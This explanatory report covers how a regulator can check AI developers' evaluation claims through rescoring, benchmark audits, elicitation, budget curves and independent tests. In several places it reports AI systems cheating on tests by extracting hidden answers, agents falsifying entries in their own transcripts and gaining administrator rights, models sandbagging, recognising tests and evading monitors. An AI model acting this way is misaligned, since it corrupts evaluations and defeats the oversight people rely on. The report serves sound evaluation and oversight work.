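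Recomputing the headline figures usually turns up small errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 lists a correction to one benchmark score, from 70.7% to 70.6%. An error that small matters only if the score is very close to a threshold.

Rescoring takes more work. The regulator could begin with 100 of the developer's 270 failures, mixed with some successes so that readers can't guess the original verdict. A reader who knows that an attempt failed may look for a reason. Suppose 11 of the 100 actually succeeded and the original successes were scored correctly. Then about 30 of the 270 failures were mis-scored, and the corrected score is about 52%. Because the regulator read only a sample, a full reading could put the score anywhere from about 49% to 55%. That range includes the 50% threshold, so the regulator should read the other 170 failures too.

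### When the scoring rules are wrong

Readers who apply the developer's scoring rules will repeat any mistakes in them. OpenAI found many such mistakes in SWE-bench Verified, which AI developers widely used to measure programming ability. It is a set of 500 coding problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and has to write a change that passes automated tests it never sees.

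OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, or 27.6% of the set, that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 7 had other faults. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

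The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who failed all of them would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The missing 19 points were therefore a poor measure of what models couldn't do.

Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, but many of the faults came to light only after strong models kept failing the same problems. That is a good reason for a regulator to ask for run records as well as the test questions. OpenAI audited only problems that its model tended to fail, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362. Choosing problems this way works well for finding tests that are too strict, but poorly for finding ones that are too lenient.

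The run records also contained signs of an error in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these attempts, the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a feature that the hidden tests required, suggesting that the material was in its training data. To find out how common this was, OpenAI had another model question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. OpenAI needed these new tests to confirm the suspicion that the records had raised.

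OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. NeuronFeed reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

### How much the treatment of cheating can matter

Even when the tests are sound, people can reasonably disagree about how to score an attempt. Suppose that in 40 of the 270 failed attempts, the model found the answers in a hidden file and copied them. The developer's score stays at 46% if cheating counts as failure, rises to 54% if it counts as success, and becomes 50% (230 out of 460) if the regulator discards those attempts.

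METR faced a much more extreme case in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

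| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR ran these tests itself rather than reanalyzing OpenAI's data, but a regulator with a developer's run records would face the same choice.

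METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years.

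The best rule depends partly on the danger being assessed. If the worry is that a model could do scientific research alone, copying an answer is poor evidence that it can. If the worry is hacking, an unexpected way into a protected file may be what the regulator needs to know about. In either case, the regulator should publish the result under every defensible rule, because if it can pick one afterwards, it can get the answer it wants as easily as a developer can.

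Rescoring also can't show how the model would have behaved under different instructions. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

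### A survey of sixteen employees

The last step is to compare the result with the claim. The most detailed public example is METR's May 2026 review of a claim by Anthropic. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research and development (R&D) as "very low". The risk is that AI could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between nations, or that AI systems with dangerous goals could use the same ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from being able to fully automate R&D.

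Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* therefore reanalyzes people's answers rather than run records. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations and some results of internal monitoring. METR also had unpublished material from its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, a review it published in March (METR, 2026).

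The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Eleven of the 16 participants chose it at first. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

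METR found that this count was wrong because one of the five people had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one, although it told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review, then removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR did the same with a smaller complaint, that the report had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements.

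A reanalyst could also have counted the answers differently. Leaving out the missing response gives 0 of 15 people who thought the threshold had been met, and assuming the worst about it gives 1 of 16. If only first answers count, 5 of 16 people (31%) declined to call the replacement unlikely. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and METR thought this could bias the results towards low risk. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

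METR could correct the count of answers but couldn't change the question employees had been asked. An employee who thinks the chance is 1% and one who thinks it is 45% both have to choose "<50%". Sixteen people with either opinion would produce the same survey result, and asking 1,600 people wouldn't distinguish the two opinions. Similarly, a weak model and a poorly elicited strong one can get the same score. METR recommended adding an answer such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

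METR also thought that the survey's wording could lead employees to understate what the model could do. Employees learned from the survey's title and opening that it would help decide whether the model reached ASL-4, the next level in Anthropic's system of safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can judge a model's capabilities well, because its own randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of their estimates.

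METR considered the small sample a lesser problem. Even if the 16 employees had been a random sample and had all honestly said no, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A bigger survey would narrow that range, but further analysis of the answers Anthropic already had cannot fix any of these faults.

Two other objections did not depend on the survey. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for every other kind of R&D, and METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. Anthropic also treated full automation as the point where the danger begins. METR replied that if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. An outsider can make objections like these without data, but can't use them to work out how large the risk is.

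METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was persuaded partly by its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, which it had not run for this review, and partly by months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a key field. The information Anthropic shared privately, such as examples of the model's mistakes, also pointed towards lower risk, but METR still considered outside evidence necessary.

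METR could reasonably draw on months of public experience because it finished its review in late April. A regulator that had to decide before the model's February release would not have had that evidence. Without independent tests, it would have had only a survey that couldn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% one. So although METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, its review gives a regulator little reason to accept another claim based on a similar survey.

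The review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. Anthropic redacted nothing but could have vetoed publication. Claims of this kind are also getting harder to check by analysis alone. According to Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. As of thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, which discusses the August report, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review.

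### More records than anyone can read

METR had only 16 survey responses, but a test of AI agents can generate far more material than a team can read. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, representing over 70,000 messages and files. The three of them spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Even if they averaged only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to finish them all.

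The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the computing credits for free, worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. The investigators say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time without the agents.

Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators spot-checked what they could but still had to defer substantially to the agents. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

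Another problem was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The AI reader often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not state explicitly that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. A regulator could reduce this risk by using models from two developers and having people read the transcripts on which the models disagree.

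It should also have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI reader marks as clean. If they read 100 and find nothing wrong, up to 3% of the clean transcripts could still contain something important, or about 39 out of 1,300. This may be good enough for estimating an average score, but it is much less reassuring if one transcript could contain the only sign of a serious danger.

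Some questions take more than a few days to answer, no matter how many AI readers are used. The Decoder reports that METR estimates a full investigation of an incident, including its causes in the model's training, could take weeks or months. The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

### Incomplete and false records

Records can be incomplete for innocent reasons. Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' isolated computing environments had reset. An unknown share also seemed to end too early. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.

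A regulator that knows how many records are missing can calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. Suppose it receives 450 of the developer's 500 records, and 207 of them, or 46%, are successes. If all 50 missing records are failures, the full score is 41.4%, and if they are all successes, it is 51.4%. With 10% of the records missing, the regulator therefore can't tell whether the full score reaches a 50% threshold. If only 10 records were missing, the range would be two percentage points instead of ten.

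False records are harder to deal with, because nothing seems to be missing. Many of the agents in the attack aimed to hide how they had cheated, and some learned to falsify entries in their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained such entries. An automated search found 96 cases but missed several others, including one by the agent that had started the message board. All the cases they found were small experiments, easy to recognize once somebody looked at them. The investigators searched for subtler falsification and found none, but they note that a highly successful attempt might leave no trace in the transcript.

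These entries did not change anyone's test score. But if 7% of the records in the 500-attempt example had a false outcome, and the regulator didn't know which ones, the true rate behind a reported 46% could be anywhere from 39% to 53%. Reading the same records more carefully might not narrow that range.

A second source can help to check the transcripts. The investigators could compare them with the message board, which the agents had written to separately. The transcripts also matched Hugging Face's account of when it had cut the agents off. However, by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but they couldn't rule it out.

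Wijk and colleagues also depended on OpenAI for all the transcripts and board messages. They could ask for more data but couldn't collect it from the company's systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no evidence to the contrary. But a developer that wanted to deceive a regulator could invent a complete and consistent set of records, and the regulator might go through all five steps without finding anything wrong. To catch the deception, the regulator would need a record that the developer didn't write, or would have to run the test again.

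## What the records cannot show about elicitation

Even complete and truthful records cover only the methods that the developer tried. In the hacking example, rescoring the records raised the score from 12% to 15%, but reaching 27% required a new test with better tools, more attempts and a larger budget. The size of such a gap depends on which parts of the elicitation were weak.

### Changing one thing at a time

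Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with very little money. They tested a fairly small open-weight coding model on 36 puzzles from a hacking contest for high school students. With the original harness and up to 20 rounds of commands, the model solved 58% of them on a single try. The researchers then tried five ways of raising the score, with a budget of eight hours on a high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The best method raised the score to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

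After each failed attempt, the model read what it had done and rewrote the task description in the prompt before trying again. This worked better than repeating the same prompt and needed only one extra call to the model each time. Allowing more attempts or more rounds of commands also helped, but with diminishing returns, partly because the agent often got stuck repeating one command.

Wei and colleagues also had the model redesign its own harness by proposing new sequences of planning, reasoning and tool use, which they tested on 54 practice puzzles. Some of the new designs beat the original, but results varied widely between designs. The researchers further trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts. Five passes over this data improved its scores on new puzzles, but ten passes made its answers less varied, which lowered its scores when it had many tries.

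These puzzles were easy and the model is old, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to a frontier model. The low cost of $36 is more relevant, because a regulator can't reasonably assume that attackers won't spend that much.

For current models, the best evidence concerns computing budget, which evaluators usually measure in tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six frontier models on five benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average, but the gain varied widely between models and the test used only 12 problems. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual limit was already about 16 million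 tokens, nearly doubling it added only 0.3 points.

Models' scores on hacking tests depend strongly on their token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes work with the security company Irregular in which models solved about 8% of tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' time horizon for hacking (here, the length of task they complete 80% of the time) rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

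A task may be impossible without the right tools, since a model that can't run code can't check whether its attack works. Refusals also hide ability. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. Its score is 30%, but without the refusals it could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. It would be 50% if the model solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the others. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report how many samples refusals compromised, which would at least let a regulator calculate this range.

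### Repeated attempts

An attacker can often try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 20, this is about 64%, so a model that looks nearly harmless on a single try would probably succeed at least once for someone who tries 20 times.

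Real attempts are often correlated, because a model has the same knowledge gaps on every try. Suppose a model averages 5% on 100 tasks when it tries each one once. If it has a 5% chance on every task, it will solve about 64 of them at least once in 20 tries at each. But if it has a 50% chance on ten tasks and no chance on the other 90, it will solve only about ten, however often it tries.

A regulator can tell these two models apart if the developer recorded several attempts at each task. If c of n recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the standard estimate of the chance that at least one of k tries works is

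1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The regulator calculates this for each task and averages the results. It works only when k is no larger than n. The developer who made five attempts at each of 100 tasks has supplied good evidence about five tries, but any claim about 50 tries is a guess.

The formula can also give too low a figure. Both formulas treat every try as unaffected by earlier ones, but an attacker who learns from each failure, as the model did in the prompt-rewriting experiment, will improve from one try to the next.

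More tries help most when someone can recognize a success and is free to start again. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer to each question on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The extra submissions added 25 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct, but only 9 points when they didn't. Hackers usually know when they have broken in, but Wei and colleagues point out that a login page may lock them out after a few failures. The regulator therefore has to choose k, the number of tries, to fit the danger, and the developer's choice may not be suitable.

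### One model, two harnesses

The clearest recent case of a harness changing a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. The case shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model, although the benchmark doesn't test dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. The headline scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* were 62.7% and 99.9%.

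| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and summarizes long histories, a technique called compaction, so Astra can build on earlier work.

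The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. Astra got 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so changing the harness raised the score by about 36 points. It also cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000. Better elicitation doesn't always cost more, and a developer can't assume that a large budget makes up for a poor harness.

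Neither score alone shows what Astra can do. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and 62.7% is the right figure for that comparison. But it underestimates what a capable user could achieve by turning on the memory features. The 99.9% figure comes closer, but it is so near the maximum that it can't show how much harder the games could get before Astra failed. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. In a third harness, where Astra could run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planning software. ARC Prize treats the results from that harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

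Comparing scores from different harnesses can be as misleading as choosing a weak harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

The lower score came from the harness of ARC Prize, which is independent of OpenAI. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, so its staff read the attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to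 38.3%. The company would have had much less reason to investigate a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

### Warning signs in the records

A regulator could have found the same fault by reading the transcripts, because the model had to keep working out the game from the beginning. Run records contain several such signs.

| What the regulator finds | What it suggests | What only a new run can settle |
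|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Safety training has hidden some ability | How many of the refused tasks the model can do |
| Tool errors or missing files | The harness or the task is broken | The score with everything working |
| Attempts that stop at the budget limit | The model ran out of tokens or time | Whether it would have finished |
| Successes that still arrive close to the limit | A larger budget would raise the score | How far the score would rise |
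| The same command over and over | The model is stuck | Whether a new prompt or harness would help |
| The model repeating work it has already done | The harness loses its reasoning | The score with better memory |

These warning signs give a regulator good grounds to reject a submission or ask for more tests, but the regulator can rarely use them to work out a corrected score. OpenAI's staff had to run the games again to learn that forgetting had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points. The records also don't include results from methods nobody tried, so an absence of warning signs is weak evidence that the elicitation was strong enough.

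How strong elicitation needs to be depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's promise to match its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. This is the right standard, but the developer's framework gives little detail about those resources, so a regulator couldn't check whether the developer had kept its promise.

### Extending the budget curve

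A regulator can partly make up for a small computing budget without running new tests. If the records show how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded, the regulator can count the successes that came within 1 million tokens, 2 million and so on up to the limit. If the resulting curve of score against budget is still rising at the limit, the reported score is only a lower bound. On AISI's hacking tasks, the curves of all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still rising at 50 million tokens.

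The regulator can then try to extend the curve. AISI found that on its hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is roughly 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. A developer that stopped at 8 million tokens would report about 16%, below a 20% threshold. From the scores between 2 million and 8 million tokens, the regulator could estimate that the model would cross the threshold at about 14 million.

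This would be a good reason to demand a longer test, but the regulator couldn't be sure of the figure. The curve has to flatten at some point, since no score can exceed 100%, and the records don't show where. It can also stay at zero for a long time and then rise, as it did in the simulated network attack that no model finished on less than 30 million tokens. A regulator whose records stopped at 10 million would have had no completed attacks to extrapolate from. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra budget, so curves for older models are a poor guide too. AISI still lists it as an open question whether evaluators can estimate performance at high budgets from runs at lower ones.

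Even a perfect budget curve applies only to the harness that produced it. In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 54.8% to 59.3% to 62.7% over the three highest reasoning settings. Anyone extrapolating from those scores would have expected slightly more than 62.7% from still more reasoning, and could not have predicted the 98.6% in the other harness.

A flat curve can mislead for the same reason. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues found that budgets far above the usual one added only about 0.3 points. Counting any answer above the median score as a success, they also found that letting models submit more than one answer raised the success rate by about 14 points. A regulator that saw only the flat budget curve might have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

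### When the model recognizes the test

All these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognizes a test may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Either would bias the result even if the developer had used the best available harness and a large budget.

The evidence on sandbagging so far is fairly reassuring. AISI found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but had no evidence that they do it spontaneously. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that a high score might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its abilities. The model still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly. But a regulator with only the scores would not have seen that, in 52% of these samples, the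 model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized an alignment test (a test of whether a model's goals and conduct are safe), compared with none in the versions without the threat.

Outsiders might not notice if a model deliberately underperformed. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team train five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and asked a second team to find them. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, and mistook all three normal models for underperforming ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

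Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models had hidden it. A single correct worked example from the test restored full performance in the underperforming models. It also improved some of the honest ones, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming. A regulator deciding whether a model is too capable to release may not need to settle this, because the recovered ability is dangerous either way. This result may be optimistic, since Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, and a model that did so for reasons of its own might resist retraining.

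Poor elicitation is harder to correct in alignment tests than in capability tests. Success on a capability test is hard to fake, so a checker can keep trying new elicitation methods until the model succeeds. A checker who sees good behaviour in an alignment test can't tell whether the model is well behaved or has recognized the test, and has no correct example to train the model on.

Searching the transcripts for a model's remarks about being tested helps only a little. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models, all much smaller than frontier models, looking for a pattern in each model's internal activity that separated test questions from ordinary conversations. At the layer where it worked best, the pattern identified the test question in more than 70% of pairs containing one of each, in every model. But when another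 AI model read 3,000 responses from each model, it found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The strength of the internal pattern also poorly predicted which responses would mention a test.

This doesn't prove that the models understood they were being tested, let alone that they changed their behaviour. Test questions differ in style from ordinary conversations, which may partly explain the pattern. But a regulator can't conclude that a model took the test for real use just because it never mentions being tested in the transcripts. When models do mention it often, the results may become unusable. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often wrote that it was in a test.

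Developers have tried to suppress evaluation awareness by adjusting a model's internal activity during tests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) cites two reasons to doubt this method. The adjustments overlap with the model's representation of what the user wants, so they may change more than intended, and unrelated adjustments can have as much effect as those designed to suppress evaluation awareness.

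### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Evaluation awareness was central to METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. In the report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It based this partly on an alignment assessment, in which it used simulated scenarios, studied the model's internal workings and monitored its use, and found no evidence of dangerous goals.

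The main disagreement in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerned the sensitivity of that assessment, meaning how likely it was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of having dangerous goals and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment catches 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 30%, because most dangerous models recognize the scenarios and behave well, an identical clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%.

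METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognize artificial scenarios, and thought such scenarios were not very informative unless Anthropic also studied how often the model recognized them and how this affected its behaviour. METR also knew of misconduct that the assessment had missed, some of it from its own tests. For example, while measuring time horizons, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous version, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. None of the missed misconduct was severe, but it made METR think that other problems might remain undetected.

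Some of METR's other objections were about elicitation. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to reason in ways that a monitor couldn't follow, but had not tried to draw that ability out with further training. METR had preliminary results suggesting that the earlier Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring even with its written reasoning turned off. Anthropic itself said elicitation was too weak for it to trust the results of another test, which checked whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it.

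METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Real use is valuable evidence because most of it isn't a test, so a model is less likely to behave unusually well. But a few weeks without major incidents are better evidence against frequent, visible failures than against rare or well-hidden sabotage.

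An independent test before release would have helped with some of these problems. An outside checker could train the model to reveal hidden reasoning, try a better harness or raise the budget until the score stopped rising. For the alignment assessment, the checker could use scenarios that Anthropic had never seen or trained against, which might uncover different misconduct. But the model might recognize these scenarios as tests as easily as Anthropic's, so if it behaved well in both, both results could be misleading for the same reason.

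## What independent tests add and where they fail

An independent test does not depend on how well the developer elicited the model's capabilities, but the outside tester has to get every choice in the test right itself, usually with less time and less knowledge of the model than the developer has.

### Building a test from the harm

Britain's AI Security Institute starts with the harm it wants to prevent, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Its staff map the steps by which an AI system could contribute to that harm, and look for abilities that would remove an obstacle for the attacker. Some of this work needs secret government information about how real attackers operate, which most other evaluators don't have.

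The test then has to cover each of those abilities, because AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another. The prompts also have to resemble those of the person who might misuse the model. An expert's prompts would not show what a novice could do, so if the concern is novices, AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users. Where the harmful act is too dangerous to test directly, experts have to confirm that the substitute tasks represent it fairly.

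AISI begins with automated tests, which take days, and moves on to slower methods if the results are surprising or worrying. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model themselves. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model versus existing tools such as internet search. AISI doesn't yet know how often a quick test misses something that a slower one would find.

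Independent tests should use tasks that are new to the model. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale developed it with CAISI, which the US government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale's Max Fenkell explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn widely distributed tests, so governments need their own. Scale ran about 30 models on the questions, and the best got roughly 67% right.

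A good test also includes tasks that no current model can do, so that it can still measure the next one. The security company Irregular groups its hacking challenges by predicted difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the hardest group.

Next, the checker has to obtain the right version of the model. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide dangerous abilities. If the weights are public, CAISI can run the model on its own servers, but it still has to choose a configuration. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in two numerical precisions, and CAISI used the less precise one because Z.ai seemed to serve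 that version to customers (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Rerunning a developer's tests can check the checker's own setup as well as the developer's results. When CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, it got matching results, which suggested that it had installed the model correctly.

The elicitation budget needs a definition too. CAISI counts weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

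An agent rereads its history at every step, so its total input can be very large. If it writes 300,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and processes 29 million in total, these count as 300,000, 115,000 and 580,000 after weighting, or about 1 million weighted tokens. Two evaluators who both report "a million tokens" may therefore have given a model very different amounts of work if they count tokens differently.

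The checker can also make a model look too capable by improving its prompts on the same tasks it later uses for the test, because the score then partly reflects that tuning. AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and testing. It also checks its automated graders against human experts, and compares each model with people or other models, since a score of 40% means little on its own.

Finally, the checker reports how uncertain the result is. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, argues in a guide that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when analysing results. CAISI did this in its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

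### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. Its own results suggested that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April and concluded that it was closer in capability to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

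CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance so that it couldn't choose them based on their results. The capability comparison used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two contained tasks that DeepSeek was unlikely to have seen: a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, to check for configuration errors. For tasks that required tools, it gave every model the same basic harness. The budget was 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking benchmark, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified.

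| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, restricted) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
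| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

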